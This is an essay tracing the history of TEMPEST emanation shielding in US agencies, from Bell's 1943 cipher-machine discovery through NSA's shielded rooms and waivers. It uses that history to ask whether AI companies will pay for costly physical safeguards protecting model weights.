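# What the history of TEMPEST shielding says about whether AI companies will pay for physical security

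## What is TEMPEST, and which physical safeguards could an AI company buy?

TEMPEST is the US government's cover name for the leaking of secret information from electrical equipment and for the work of suppressing these leaks. Machines that process secret information give off faint radio, electrical, magnetic or acoustic signals, and the signals that reveal the information are called compromising emanations. The US military learned of the problem in 1943 from Bell Telephone, whose cipher equipment it was using, and American agencies then spent decades deciding how much protection was worth having.

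Companies that build advanced AI now face a version of that decision. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from the research organisation RAND (2024), sets out what it would take to stop thieves from copying an AI model, including defences against emanations at the upper end. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains draft construction requirements, including radio-shielded rooms. Such measures are expensive and inconvenient. It is unclear whether AI companies will buy them, but the long history of TEMPEST is one example of how organisations have treated this kind of safeguard.

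### How a machine leaks

Mid-century armies used teletypewriters, electric typewriters that send text down a wire. A teletypewriter represents each character as a pattern of five on-or-off pulses, which it forms by opening and closing relays (switches worked by electromagnets). Every time a relay switches, the current in its circuit jumps, which changes the electromagnetic field around it. Part of that field's energy travels outward as a radio wave, so the relay acts as a very weak, crude transmitter. The jump also disturbs the voltage on any wire connected to the machine, and the field can induce a copy of that disturbance in unconnected wires and pipes nearby.

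According to *TEMPEST: A Signal Problem*, a declassified article from the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects US government communications, the signals can in some cases travel half a mile or more through the air. They may travel a mile or more along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes.

An eavesdropper needs an antenna, or a tap on one of those lines, and equipment to amplify and record the signal. The recording shows a row of spikes. The listener knows the five-pulse code, so the pattern of spikes and gaps identifies each letter. Blurring the pattern does not necessarily prevent this. By 1955 engineers had tried rebuilding teletypewriters so that all the relays worked at once, which produced one spike per character instead of five. The size of the spike still differed between characters, presumably because different characters worked different numbers of relays, and analysts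 could still read the text without much trouble.

Computers leak in the same way. The security engineer Ross Anderson (2020), in the chapter *Side Channels* of his textbook *Security Engineering*, recalls a school computer centre in 1972 where a radio tuned to the machine's clock frequency gave out a whistle that changed with the data. A schoolmate made the computer play a tune by writing routines of different lengths. In a typical modern laptop, the line that carries the picture through the hinge to the screen also leaks. Anderson's colleague Markus Kuhn reconstructed the picture on a Toshiba laptop from several rooms away, through three plasterboard walls. Because a screen redraws the same image many times a second, Kuhn could average twelve successive frames, about a sixth of a second of signal, which tended to cancel random noise and preserve the picture.

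Machines can leak information through power lines and sound as well as radio. Cipher machines with rotating code wheels drew more or less power depending on how many wheels were moving, which changed the voltage on the power line. Someone monitoring that line would learn about the machine's inner workings and perhaps about its key, the secret setting that protects a whole day's messages. NSA regarded the loss of a key as the worst thing that could happen, because it can expose all of those messages rather than just one. Sound could also be recorded, although a sheet of paper between the keyboard and the microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording. Ordinary acoustic tiles helped eavesdroppers by removing echoes. Computer scientists now use the broader term "side channel" for any physical trace of a computation, including power use and timing, from which an outsider can infer secrets.

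### Shielding, filtering, masking and distance

Bell's engineers suggested three remedies, and the army soon turned to a fourth that needs no engineering at all.

Shielding means enclosing the equipment in metal. Radio waves that strike a metal wall drive currents in it, and those currents create a field that largely cancels the original on the far side. A microwave oven's case and the perforated sheet in its door contain radiation this way. A shielded enclosure can be a cabinet around one machine or a whole room. Its weak points are the seams, vents and cable holes.

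Filters reduce the signals that leak out along cables, but not those that radiate through the air. A filter on a power line lets the slowly alternating mains current through and blocks the fast pulses that carry information. When technicians fitted filters to a leaky American cipher machine in the early 1950s, the signals on its lines mostly disappeared, but the radiation through the air continued as before.

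Masking hides the signal in noise. An early US rule let a station meet its obligations by running at least ten teletypewriters at once, so that an interceptor would pick up overlapping signals from all of them.

The alternative under the same rule was a control zone, an area around the equipment that the station keeps free of eavesdroppers. The rule called for 200 feet in every direction. According to NSA's article, the figure was arbitrary. It was the largest zone that the authorities thought most stations could maintain. A station that could manage neither the zone nor the ten machines could ask for a waiver, official permission to operate without the protection. In 1962 an American officer in Japan, on a routine inspection of such a zone, noticed a hidden antenna under the eaves of a government hospital's carport, perhaps a hundred feet from his cipher room. It was gone by the next day.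 The zone had given him a reason to look, but it evidently included property he did not control.

Anderson describes how governments later refined the use of distance into a rating system. A listener one metre away should learn nothing from Zone 0 equipment. The distance is 20 metres for Zone 1, 120 for Zone 2 and 1,200 for Zone 3. Most ordinary commercial equipment tests as Zone 2. An organisation that knows the ratings can put its most sensitive work on machines far from the perimeter and reserve shielding for places that are too close to it.

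### What an AI company has to protect

The most valuable asset is the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. RAND cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models. A thief who copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can run it without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. The weights take up terabytes, so nobody can memorise them, and moving them out unnoticed takes time.

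A 256-bit encryption key occupies 32 bytes, so a terabyte of model weights is about thirty billion times larger. This difference matters because side channels leak information slowly. RAND reports that many experts think it infeasible to leak a full set of weights this way, but that an attacker could extract a key and use it to decrypt weights obtained by other means. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich judge that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against side-channel attacks. Outside researchers have trouble checking because the chip designs are secret.

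Research secrets, such as a model's architecture or a better training method, are also small, and many more people need to know them. An engineer can memorize them and take them out of the building.

How much protection these assets need depends on who wants them. RAND defined five security levels based on the kind of attacker that a system at each level should withstand.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | Examples |
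|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, attacks sprayed at everyone |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for an easy target | Individual professional hackers, skilled groups making a modest effort |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading cyber powers | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
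| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of targets that such a state wants most |

RAND defines SL5 more cautiously than the four levels below it. A system at one of those levels can "likely" stop its attacker, while an SL5 system is one that could plausibly be claimed to stop most of its attackers. Thiergart and colleagues picture the SL5 attacker as the equivalent of a thousand people with expertise years ahead of anything public, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. In 2024 RAND thought that SL5 was not yet achievable and that companies would probably need help from the national security agencies to reach it.

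The scheme first addresses emanations at SL4. A company at that level keeps the machines that hold its weights out of sight of windows, away from thin walls shared with outsiders, and in a different room from any device it does not trust. SL5 requires protection equivalent to the US government's standard for its most closely held intelligence. The government keeps such material in a SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility), a guarded, soundproofed space that may also have radio shielding if an assessment suggests that a capable opponent could get close.

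### The physical controls and their three costs

A costly physical control, in what follows, is a safeguard in buildings or hardware that takes substantial money, time or convenience. The proposals from RAND and from Thiergart and colleagues contain six main kinds:

- Shielded rooms and racks. Thiergart and colleagues would put every computer with network access to a protected model inside a continuous radio-shielded perimeter, as a rule without windows and with no wireless devices. The machines that process the weights would sit in shielded cabinets as well.
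- Filtered power. Dedicated equipment conditions the electricity supply, so that nobody can work out from the power line what the machines are doing.
- Isolated networks. The computers that hold the weights have no connection to the outside world. Under one of RAND's SL5 designs, no more than 50 gigabytes a month may leave by any route, apart from weights sealed inside tamper-proof hardware.
- Physical limits on outgoing bandwidth. A cable that cannot carry much data caps the outflow even if an attacker controls the software. RAND suggests for SL4 a cap of around 5 percent of the size of the weights per year, at which rate a full copy would take twenty years. A thief content with a compressed copy would need less.
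- Tamper-resistant accelerators. Accelerators are the specialised chips that train and run AI models. The weights would reach the chip in encrypted form, and the chip would decrypt them only inside a part that resists physical probing. Chip vendors do not yet design their commercial products against physical attack.
- Guarded access. This means armed guards, entrances with two interlocking doors that stop one person from slipping in behind another, and a rule that nobody is ever alone with the machines.

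A company that follows current practice will not get most of these safeguards. According to *Data Center Security Standards for AI*, a gap analysis from the Foundation for American Innovation, existing data centre standards rarely recommend sufficient controls on emanations except for classified work. Waiting is also risky, because retrofitting a building already in use costs more than designing the protection in. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their first draft around the measures that a company has to plan years ahead. These include shielded buildings and new chip features, which a buyer can influence only while the vendor is still designing the chip.

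Such controls require spending on metal, filters, guards and special chips, and they also impose burdens that aren't financial. Even the smaller items can add up. An air base's operations room, for example, may have hundreds of cables leading out of it, and Anderson notes that filtering them all, while keeping the lines that carry secrets strictly apart from the rest, can cost millions.

Physical safeguards can also slow work down, and for a company in a race the delay could matter more than the money. Under RAND's SL4, a change to the code that handles the weights must wait at least a day before taking effect. Much of the popular software for debugging and studying models fails even the SL3 rules, because it gives the user full access to the weights. Thiergart and colleagues concede that their limits on outgoing data may make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.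 RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes a facility for running finished models, with hardware links that pass data in only one direction. According to the report, proven technology would suffice to build one today. The operator would have to accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so the report recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not general use.

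These safeguards also inconvenience staff, who leave their phones outside, work without daylight, and wait for a colleague before they may enter a room. Such inconvenience can lead people to quit. Anderson mentions that the Royal Navy eventually had to let sailors keep their phones on board because too many were leaving. The experts RAND consulted about SL4 and SL5 disagreed most about measures that would hurt productivity, collaboration and working culture.

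### The argument from history

There is already an economic reason to expect AI companies to buy too little of this protection. A private firm does not bear the whole cost of a breach, since some of the harm falls on national security and on other companies, and Grunewald and Brass Gershovich conclude that such firms are likely to underinvest. The argument from the TEMPEST history is a different one, and it goes as follows:

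1. The US military learned in 1943 that one of its cipher machines leaked. The problem was apparently forgotten after the war, until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951. Both before and after that gap, US agencies had strong reasons to shield their machines, and often they declined, postponed or waived the protection all the same.
2. Where an agency did install protection, its own staff sometimes undermined it, by leaving it unused or by working around it.
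3. AI companies that consider shielded rooms, isolated networks and the other physical controls face similar costs in money, speed and convenience.
4. AI companies will therefore skip such controls unless something compels them to buy the equipment and keep it in use.

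## Why did the Signal Corps turn down Bell's shielded cipher machine?

The Signal Corps, the US Army's communications branch, turned down Bell's shielded machine because it was impractical. According to the declassified accounts, existing machines would have had to go back for rebuilding, heat built up inside the new casing, and the casing got in the way of repairs and the controls. None of the accounts gives price as a reason.

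The fullest account comes from David Boak, an NSA official who lectured to new employees in 1966. Boak entered the field after the war and did not witness the events. His *A History of U.S. Communications Security* (1973) relies on wartime memoranda and conference reports that Bell had kept. NSA's 1972 article, *TEMPEST*, matches his lecture almost word for word, so it adds little independent support. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (1995), by the NSA historian Thomas Johnson, gives a shorter version that agrees with Boak on the main points and is based mainly on another NSA lecture from 1971.

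### The spikes on the oscilloscope

The machine was a mixer called the 131-B2, which Bell rented and sold to the military for enciphering teletypewriter messages. It combined each message with a key, using a method that the AT&T engineer Gilbert Vernam devised in 1917. The message and the key were both patterns of holes in paper tape, with five positions per character. At each position, the mixer sent a pulse if exactly one of the tapes had a hole (Klein, 2003, *Securing Record Communications*). If a letter was 11000 and the key was 10110, the mixer sent 01110. The receiving station combined 01110 with its own copy of the key to get 11000 back.

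If the key is random and never reused, an interceptor who has only the transmitted pulses cannot recover the message with any amount of computing power. But the mixer had to handle the original message to encipher it, and its relays gave off signals in the process.

In 1943 a researcher in a Bell laboratory noticed by accident that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the room showed a spike each time the mixer advanced one step. Johnson puts the distance at thirty feet or more. The researcher then found that the spikes revealed the plain text, the message before encipherment, so an eavesdropper could read it without breaking the cipher.

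Bell had assured the military that the equipment was secure, so it reported the problem to the Signal Corps. The officers doubted that an enemy could exploit such tiny signals in the field. Boak reports, as hearsay, that they replied with something like "Don't you realize there's a war on?" They refused to halt their cipher operations over a laboratory curiosity and told Bell to prove that the danger was real.

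Bell's engineers moved into a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet across the street from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had produced about 75 percent of the plain text the centre had been processing. Boak remarks that analysts had rarely equalled that speed since. The separate building and working cipher centre made the test realistic in the ways the officers cared about, though the engineers had the advantage of knowing the machine extremely well.

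### The machine Bell offered

The test convinced the Signal Corps that the problem was serious, and it asked Bell to investigate and supply modifications that would suppress the signals. In about six months, Bell's engineers had identified three ways the mixer leaked: radio waves through the air, signals along wires, and the magnetic fields around its relays. The magnetic fields were hard to suppress, but even strong ones faded within about 30 feet, so they mattered only if a listener could get very close.

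The signals in the air and on the wires were a harder problem. Boak explains that they could span a very wide range of frequencies, and that five copies of the same machine might each radiate differently. A single machine's signals could change from one day to the next, with the humidity or as its contacts became pitted. A shield therefore had to block many kinds of signal at once. A filter had to be nearly perfect, and on the outgoing line it also had to pass the enciphered message while stopping the faint copy of the plain text that travelled with it.

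Bell built a modified mixer, the 131-A-1, with both shielding and filters. The engineers had to enclose the machine almost completely to contain its signals, and this led to most of the Signal Corps' objections.

The first reason was that the Signal Corps would have had to send its mixers back for rebuilding in the middle of a war, because technicians could not fit the 131-A-1 design in the field. The casing also trapped heat and made the controls hard to reach, which slowed the operators down.

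The shielding also made maintenance extremely difficult, and these machines needed a lot of it. The War Department's manual for the equipment, *Teletypewriter Set 131B2* (1946), instructed technicians to remove relays for inspection, then clean and readjust any that failed. With the mixer sealed in metal, this routine work would have taken longer. Boak calls the 131-A-1 a "monster", and the Signal Corps bought none.

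### Did price decide it?

Some later accounts attribute the refusal at least partly to cost. Interelectronix, a commercial vendor, writes on its website that the modified mixer was too difficult to maintain and "too expensive to deploy". The company is a poor authority on the episode, since the same page mistakes Bell, a company, for a man who died in 1951. Cipher Machines and Cryptology, a website on the history of the subject, attributes the refusal to heat, weight and difficulty of use, and doesn't mention money.

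Boak does use the word "expensive" in his lecture shortly before he describes the 131-A-1, but he is talking about filters in general, which become "big, heavy, and expensive" when they have to stop nearly everything. A later writer could easily have applied the word to the Signal Corps's refusal by mistake, though I know of no evidence that the error arose this way.

Boak does not mention the price of the 131-A-1. He discusses money freely elsewhere, so he would probably have said so if Bell's papers had recorded a dispute over cost. For example, he recalls designing very secure systems as a young man and seeing customers choose weaker ones that were "simpler, or faster, or cheaper". He also mentions the complaint that NSA was pricing security out of the market.

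The military also accepted a heavy burden to keep its most sensitive messages secret. A one-time tape system uses up one character of key for every character of message. Klein describes "mountains" of tape that people had to produce, check, distribute, account for and destroy. All this work limited the method to the most sensitive traffic.

A lower price would not have made the 131-A-1 run cooler or made it easier to repair. Money must still have mattered somewhat, since shipping and rebuilding the mixers would have cost something, as would any spares to cover for them. But for a buyer in the Signal Corps's position, the time and inconvenience involved may be enough to rule out a safeguard it could otherwise afford.

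### The wartime case for refusing

The military had good reasons to keep the old mixers running. It needed its teletypewriter links every day, and a station without a mixer would presumably have had to use a slower cipher or send less. Boak warns his students that if security becomes too elaborate, customers may send messages unencrypted, so withdrawing the 131-B2 could have exposed more messages than the leak did.

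The leak was also harder to exploit than an ordinary weakness in a cipher. An enemy could intercept radio traffic from hundreds of miles away, but to pick up these emanations it had to get close to an American cipher centre, or tap one of its lines, and stay there unnoticed. Boak describes such work as difficult and often dangerous, and says the equipment has to be small and portable. Johnson writes that the Germans knew they could obtain plain text this way at close range, but he reports no case in which they did this to the Americans.

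I think the Signal Corps' refusal was defensible, and perhaps correct. But the wartime argument only justified keeping an imperfect machine until something better came along. Ending the search for something better is harder to defend, particularly after the war, when machines could go back to a workshop without putting operations at risk.

### A hundred feet, and then nothing

The Signal Corps warned commanders about the leak and advised them to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their communications centres. If that figure is accurate, the zone extended only about 50 feet from the centre, and Bell's engineers, who had read the traffic on Varick Street from 80 feet away, would have been outside it.

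Johnson's phrase "100-foot area" could also mean a radius of 100 feet. A zone that size would have included the engineers' building, but a commander in Manhattan was unlikely to gain control of the property across the street. The smaller zone would have been enough for the magnetic fields, which faded within that distance. Neither zone would have stopped signals from travelling out of it on wires.

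The zone was attractive because it required no new equipment and left the mixers in service. It also made local commanders responsible for finding the guards and the space. The Varick Street test had shown that outsiders could read the traffic, which was enough to get six months of research and a prototype. But the purchase depended on whether Signal Corps stations could work with the 131-A-1, so a more impressive demonstration would not have changed the decision. The test did make it awkward for the Signal Corps to do nothing, and the zone gave it an inexpensive way to respond.

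The equipment stayed in use. The War Department issued a manual for it in May 1944, covering both Army and Navy installations, and a new edition in February 1946. By then the people who knew about the leak were returning to civilian life. Their files were "retired, dispersed, and destroyed", in the words of both Boak and the 1972 article, and American cryptologists did nothing more about the problem for about seven years. Bell kept at least some of its own records, so Boak could later tell the story.

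Even a new warning in the late 1940s led to no action. Ryon Page, a specialist in American cipher machines, and a colleague were walking past the cipher centre at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking headquarters, when they heard a rotor machine clunking inside. Page wondered what an enemy could learn by working out which rotors were moving. Analysts concluded that this would harm security, then filed their assessments for future reference.

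Other countries apparently remembered more about the technique. Johnson writes that the Soviet Union was using it by the 1950s and had very likely learned it from captured Germans.

### The second discovery

In 1951, while experimenting with the same model, the 131-B2, the CIA found that it could read plain text about a quarter of a mile down the signal line. The CIA told the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA), which the military had created in 1949 by merging the separate services' cipher organisations. NSA took over AFSA's role in 1952.

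This time the government did install hardware. AFSA had filters built for the power and signal lines and fitted them to the mixers immediately. Unlike the 131-A-1, the filters could be added to machines already in service without enclosing them, which supports the practical explanation for the earlier refusal. The comparison is imperfect, because the war had ended and a different agency was making the decision.

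AFSA again relied mainly on distance to protect against radiation through the air, which the filters did not stop. It sent the 200-foot rule, with its alternatives of ten machines or a waiver, in a letter to all signals intelligence organisations, which intercept foreign communications. Boak tentatively dates the letter to November 1953, but AFSA no longer existed by then, so 1951 or 1952 is more likely.

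This rule was much more demanding than the wartime advice, because a 200-foot radius covers sixteen times the area of a zone 100 feet across. But AFSA chose 200 feet because stations could manage it, and had no measurements showing that it was safe. Boak says only that listening from that distance was much harder than from close by, and in some surroundings impractical.

The guess turned out to be reasonable for the equipment of the time. Boak later reported that signals from ordinary teletypewriters and mixers were quite difficult to exploit through the air much beyond 200 feet. The guess failed badly for the Flexowriter, an automatic electric typewriter that testers around 1960 could read from as far as 3,200 feet away. Because the rule was based on what stations could manage, nothing in it required a change when they acquired a machine whose signals carried farther.

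The other two options were easier still for some stations. A large centre that already ran ten machines could comply without changing anything. A station could also get a waiver for "operational necessity", the earliest such exemption in these accounts. This was sensible for emergencies, but it tied the exemption to how urgently a station needed to communicate, and a station with urgent traffic may well be one that an enemy especially wants to hear.

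AFSA, and then NSA, also began testing other cipher machines, and everything they tested radiated. Production continued while engineers looked for remedies. In an equipment list from about 1953, NSA described the AFSAM 9, a teletypewriter cipher machine for forward areas, as "inherently insecure" because it radiated plain text. The agency had still released it for production that April. The first production models were not due until September 1954, so NSA may have hoped to correct the fault before delivery.

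The same list covers machines that were already working. NSA assumed that the security of one Air Force mixer, the SSM-3, was compromised while technicians tried to reduce its radiation. The specifications for its successor, the SSM-33, took radiation into account from the start. The Air Force had ordered 500 units, and tests were planned for the first ones produced.

The 131-B2 mixer outlasted the agency that rediscovered its leak. In August 1955 the Army was still issuing changes to the mixer's manual, including instructions for attaching a new relay unit. In 1957 NSA began delivering the KW-26, an electronic cipher machine that, according to Boak, replaced most of the one-time-tape machines on high-level teletypewriter links.

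## What was the "meat locker", and how was protection bypassed once it existed?

The "Meat Locker" was a steel room that the CIA built to keep in both sound and radio signals. Boak mentions the nickname in his 1966 lecture, along with a prediction that nobody would agree to work in the room. He separately describes an open door on an enclosure that the Navy had bought for its computers. Encyclopedias usually combine these remarks, saying that people who had to work in such rooms disliked them, called them meat lockers and sometimes left the doors open. Boak does not say that anyone left the Meat Locker open or worked in it.

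Refusing to buy a shielded room is a purchasing decision, but leaving the door of one open defeats protection that someone has already paid for, so the two are evidence of different things. American agencies did both. They also bought dozens of shielded rooms that, as far as anyone has recorded, worked.

### A room inside a room

The rooms were a response to hidden microphones. In about 1956 the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy, became alarmed that American officials kept finding microphones in their offices and homes abroad. It set up a committee under the State Department, with members from the armed services, the FBI, the CIA and NSA. Within a few years the committee had counted several hundred microphones, all overseas and about 90 percent behind the Iron Curtain.

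Searching embassies could not solve the problem of hidden microphones. Each June the committee admitted to the Council that searchers were still behind the people hiding them. The only way to be sure an embassy was clean was to take it apart inch by inch, but local workers would then have had to rebuild it and could have planted new microphones. Searchers later found devices that a dozen earlier inspections had missed.

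The alternative was to leave the building as it was and put inside it a complete room that guards could inspect from every side. The State Department made a plastic conference room, known as the "fish-bowl", and was using several behind the Iron Curtain by the time of the lecture. But plastic does not stop radio waves, and NSA wanted protection for cipher machines as well as for conversations. The machines also needed protection from microphones, because an ordinary one in the same room could record their sounds well enough for an analyst to exploit them. According to *TEMPEST*, searchers found such microphones in Prague, Budapest, Warsaw and Moscow.

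The CIA's Meat Locker was the first enclosure to block both sound and radio signals. It was heavy and unpopular. Critics thought people needed windows and drapes and would get claustrophobia in a steel box. Boak remarks that some of these critics already spent their days in deep basements with cinder-block walls and no window within 50 yards. He favored the rooms, so he had a reason to make the objection look silly. Still, the objection differed from the heat and maintenance problems that sank Bell's 131-A-1, and better engineering could not have met it.

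### Who bought the rooms

NSA kept campaigning for shielded rooms because it had found no other complete protection against an opponent who could set up a large listening effort nearby. A control zone was of little use to an embassy in Moscow, where the opponent controlled the street outside. NSA wrote one specification for rooms that blocked both sound and radio signals, and another for cheaper rooms that blocked only radio signals. According to Boak, it took "threats, pleas, 'proofs' and persuasion" to get the State Department, the CIA and the armed services to buy a handful for their most exposed sites.

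Two of the early shielded enclosures went to the Moscow embassy, one for the State Department's code room and one for the military attachés' cipher centre. In 1964 searchers found more than 40 microphones in the building, and a large metal grid buried in the cement of the ceiling above the State Department's communications area, with a wire leading away from it. Senior officials wanted to know what the Soviets had learned. Bannerman, who chaired the US Intelligence Board's security committee, reported to the board that year in *Preliminary Damage Assessment of the Technical Surveillance Penetration of the U.S. Embassy*, and the State Department's *Estimate of Damage to U.S. Foreign Policy Interests* (1964) followed in October. Boak recalls that NSA contributed its best judgment that nobody could have exploited the cipher operations, because the shielded enclosures were in place.

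This is the clearest success in the lectures, though the evidence is NSA's opinion of a safeguard it had recommended. Boak mentions no test of the rooms in Moscow and doesn't say when they were installed. American authorities had been receiving reports of strange finds behind the Iron Curtain since 1953, and any messages the embassy enciphered before the rooms arrived would have had less protection. The rooms also did not protect conversations elsewhere in the building.

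The largest buyer Boak named was the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear weapons programme. It acquired more than 50 enclosures for computers that processed large amounts of Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets. These sites were in the United States, where eavesdropping would have been harder than in Moscow, but the commission bought the enclosures because the material was sensitive. Boak does not say who persuaded the commission, what it paid, or whether its staff kept the doors shut, so the figure is evidence that an agency would buy shielding in quantity, but not that the shielding worked.

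An earlier declassified copy of the lectures blacks out both Moscow and the Atomic Energy Commission. The names became readable in 2015, when the government released "a whole bunch of additional material", as the security writer Bruce Schneier put it in *NSA Lectures on Communications Security from 1973* (2015). Readers with only the older copy could learn about the lead balloon and the open door, but not about the biggest purchase.

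NSA also spent $134,000 on an enclosure of its own for most of the equipment that generated its keys and codes. Boak does not date the purchase, but US consumer prices have risen roughly tenfold since 1966, so if NSA bought it around then, it would cost something like $1.3 million today. Protecting this equipment made sense because a leak from it could have exposed the traffic of every customer who used the keys.

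But even NSA didn't want such rooms everywhere. Boak calls them "too cramped, inflexible, and expensive" for wide use. NSA had no shielded enclosure at Operations Building No. 1, its main site at Fort Meade in Maryland. Instead, its staff periodically inspected the surrounding area and used mobile equipment to measure the radiation that a listener there could detect. This was cheaper than shielding the building, and it was based on measurements, unlike the earlier 100-foot and 200-foot zones.

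### The Navy's open door

The Navy's enclosure was about the same size as NSA's and housed computers at the Naval Security Station in Washington. Boak adds in brackets that "they have the door open most of the time", but says nothing more about it.

An open doorway leaves a hole several feet across in the shield, and radio waves much shorter than that pass through it easily. The Navy would have kept some protection in other directions, but much less than it had paid for.

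The station's grounds may not have been large enough to make up for this. NSA's communications security staff worked at the same station until 1968, and they once drove a van full of test equipment away from their building to find out how far its signals carried. Most of the signals faded, but the testers could still read a Justowriter, an automatic typewriter that was producing maintenance manuals, from a gas station across the parking lot, about 600 feet away. They estimated that its signal would reach American University, three blocks off. NSA then put the machine in a shielded enclosure. The Navy's computers may have emitted much weaker signals than a Justowriter, and Boak reports no measurement of them.

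It is also unclear whether the computers were processing secrets while the door was open. If the operators shut it for classified work, there was no lapse. If they left it open, the reason was probably mundane, such as heat or people carrying tapes and paper in and out all day. The remark comes from an NSA official talking to new NSA employees about another service, and he may have exaggerated for a laugh. His story about how people treat heavy doors is believable, but it is too weak as evidence to support much of an argument.

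### A quieter machine, turned up again

There is better evidence of a lapse at NSA itself. In late 1956, engineers at the Naval Research Laboratory began making the signals weak instead of trying to trap strong ones. They redesigned the keyer, the circuit that sends the pulses, to run on one or two volts instead of 60 or 120, and on millionths of an amp instead of thousandths. NSA built several hundred one-time-tape mixers with the new circuit and a little shielding and filtering. An eavesdropper could in theory have exploited the older parts' signals from about half a mile away. Testers could not detect the new parts' signals beyond 20 feet, so the area where an eavesdropper could hide had shrunk by a factor of about 17,000.

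NSA put the low-voltage circuit into its new electronic cipher machine, the KW-26, and into every cipher machine it produced afterwards. The communicators who would run the machines objected. They accepted that low voltage worked when the printer stood next to the cipher machine, but many stations had printers in distant rooms, ran several printers from one keyer, or routed signals through switchboards. The communicators insisted that weak signals would be unreliable in these setups.

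They had a point about the equipment. A teleprinter of the time used about 60 milliamps to work the magnets that selected each letter, and the old high-level signal supplied that current directly. *US Navy Teletype Equipment and Emanations Security*, a page on an enthusiast website, describes the extra module that later teleprinters used to convert a weak 6-volt signal to 60 milliamps. A station that adopted low voltage without such modules would have had trouble driving its printers.

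NSA compromised by making the protection optional. Each KW-26 could send either the weak signals or the old strong ones, and almost every installation went without full suppression. This included CRITICOM, the network for urgent intelligence reports, which NSA controlled more than any other network. Klein writes that the first production order, for 1,500 machines, was for CRITICOM and related intelligence work, and that later orders brought the total to more than 14,000. He does not mention the keying option, but he complains that the services' demands for so many modes and speeds delayed the machine and raised its cost, and he doubts that anyone used more than three or four of the combinations.

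Boak was admitting a failure by his own agency, so he is more believable here than he is about the Navy's door. But he doesn't say how many installations there were, and "without full suppression" could mean they had some filtering and shielding. The KW-26 enciphered its messages with either signal. The military later made 6-volt signalling its standard for teleprinters and sold converters for the old ones, so users evidently no longer had to choose between a machine with low emissions and a working printer.

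NSA had a second lesson in users' complaints a few years later with NESTOR, a family of units that enciphered voice radio and had nothing to do with emanations. Its failure in Vietnam, which Boak describes in his second volume (1981), is the best-documented case in the lectures of people having protection and not using it. NSA ran a crash programme to build 17,000 units and paid a $3 million bonus for quick delivery. The stock passed 30,000, but the best estimates in 1970 were that only about one in ten was in use.

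Users complained that NESTOR shortened the range of their radios. NSA's tests at home had found no effect, and repeated investigations confirmed the result, but NSA engineers who went to Vietnam reported that the range fell by 10 percent or more. The tests had used perfectly tuned radios, and technicians in the field had neither the training nor the instruments to tune them that well. Users also complained about a delay of three-fifths of a second before each transmission, which most pilots guessed was about three seconds, and about a backpack version that weighed about 54 pounds with its radio and batteries. Connecting cables ran short and the supply never recovered, because different organisations were responsible for the radios, the NESTOR units and the cables.

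Dislike of the device does not explain all of this. In a survey of about 800 people with some experience of it, 58.5 percent said that it sped up and improved their unit's operations, and 22 percent said that it got in the way. Most naval forces in the country used it towards the end of the war, after their commander threatened to ground pilots who refused and then did so. NESTOR is also a reason to take the KW-26 communicators seriously, because they too were comparing a simple demonstration, with the equipment close together, to the stations they had to run.

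### Typewriters under waiver

The Flexowriter, the automatic typewriter that testers had read from 3,200 feet, led to a different outcome. The US Intelligence Board, which coordinated the intelligence agencies, was considering such machines as standard equipment for computer input and output. In 1960 or soon afterwards, it asked the US Communications Security Board for guidance, and a new committee on compromising emanations arranged the tests. The longest range was 3,200 feet, but typical machines could be read from more than 1,000 feet, even in places with a lot of electrical noise.

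The committee responded with a policy that, in Boak's words, "upset everybody". Agencies could no longer use existing Flexowriters for classified work overseas. In the United States they could use them only for Confidential material, the lowest of the three classification levels, and only with a 400-foot security zone. An agency could avoid these limits by putting the machine in an approved shielded enclosure, or its head could waive them on grounds of operational necessity.

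An agency that followed the policy exactly, with an ordinary Flexowriter in the middle of a 400-foot zone, could still have been broadcasting readable text several hundred feet beyond the zone's edge. The committee in effect accepted that outsiders might read some Confidential material, and used the classification limit to keep anything more damaging off the machines.

It did try to provide something better. It published lists of forbidden equipment and acceptable stopgaps, and manufacturers developed some interim fixes. It also asked the Navy to develop a quiet replacement, for which the Defense Department's research office grudgingly gave the Navy about a quarter of the money it requested.

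Most users could not afford the fixes. Cost is the stated obstacle here, unlike in the surviving accounts of the 131-A-1. The CIA stopped using its Flexowriters, but most of the sites that intercepted foreign communications carried on under waivers, as a calculated risk. They almost certainly knew the danger, since they did interception themselves. Boak does not say why they carried on. They may have judged correctly that few opponents could get near them, or they may simply have needed the typewriters.

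The CIA's response should count as a success for the policy, because the agency did without an unsafe machine that it could not afford to make safe. The waivers are harder to judge. A waiver at a remote site with guards and empty land around it might not have reduced security at all. Boak doesn't give the number of waivers or their expiry dates, and he describes no case in which a waived machine leaked. He does say that the policy was still in force when he spoke, so the waivers had probably lasted for several years. His 1981 volume still describes customers who tested their computers only after installing them and accepted the risk if they thought the threat was low enough.

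### Five ways to go without protection

These cases and the wartime ones fall into five kinds of lapse, though "lapse" is a loose term because some of the decisions were sensible.

| What happened | Main example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refused at purchase | The Signal Corps turned down the 131-A-1 | Fairly good. Boak and Johnson's history agree, though both wrote long after the war |
| Replaced by something cheaper | The Signal Corps advised a 100-foot zone instead | Fairly good, and from the same later accounts |
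| Waived | Most interception sites kept their Flexowriters | Fair. An informed insider reports it, without numbers |
| Installed but switched off | Almost all KW-26 installations went without full low-voltage keying | Fair. An insider admits it about his own agency, without numbers |
| Installed but left open | The Navy left the door of its computer enclosure open | Weak. It is a single aside, with no date, reason or measurement |

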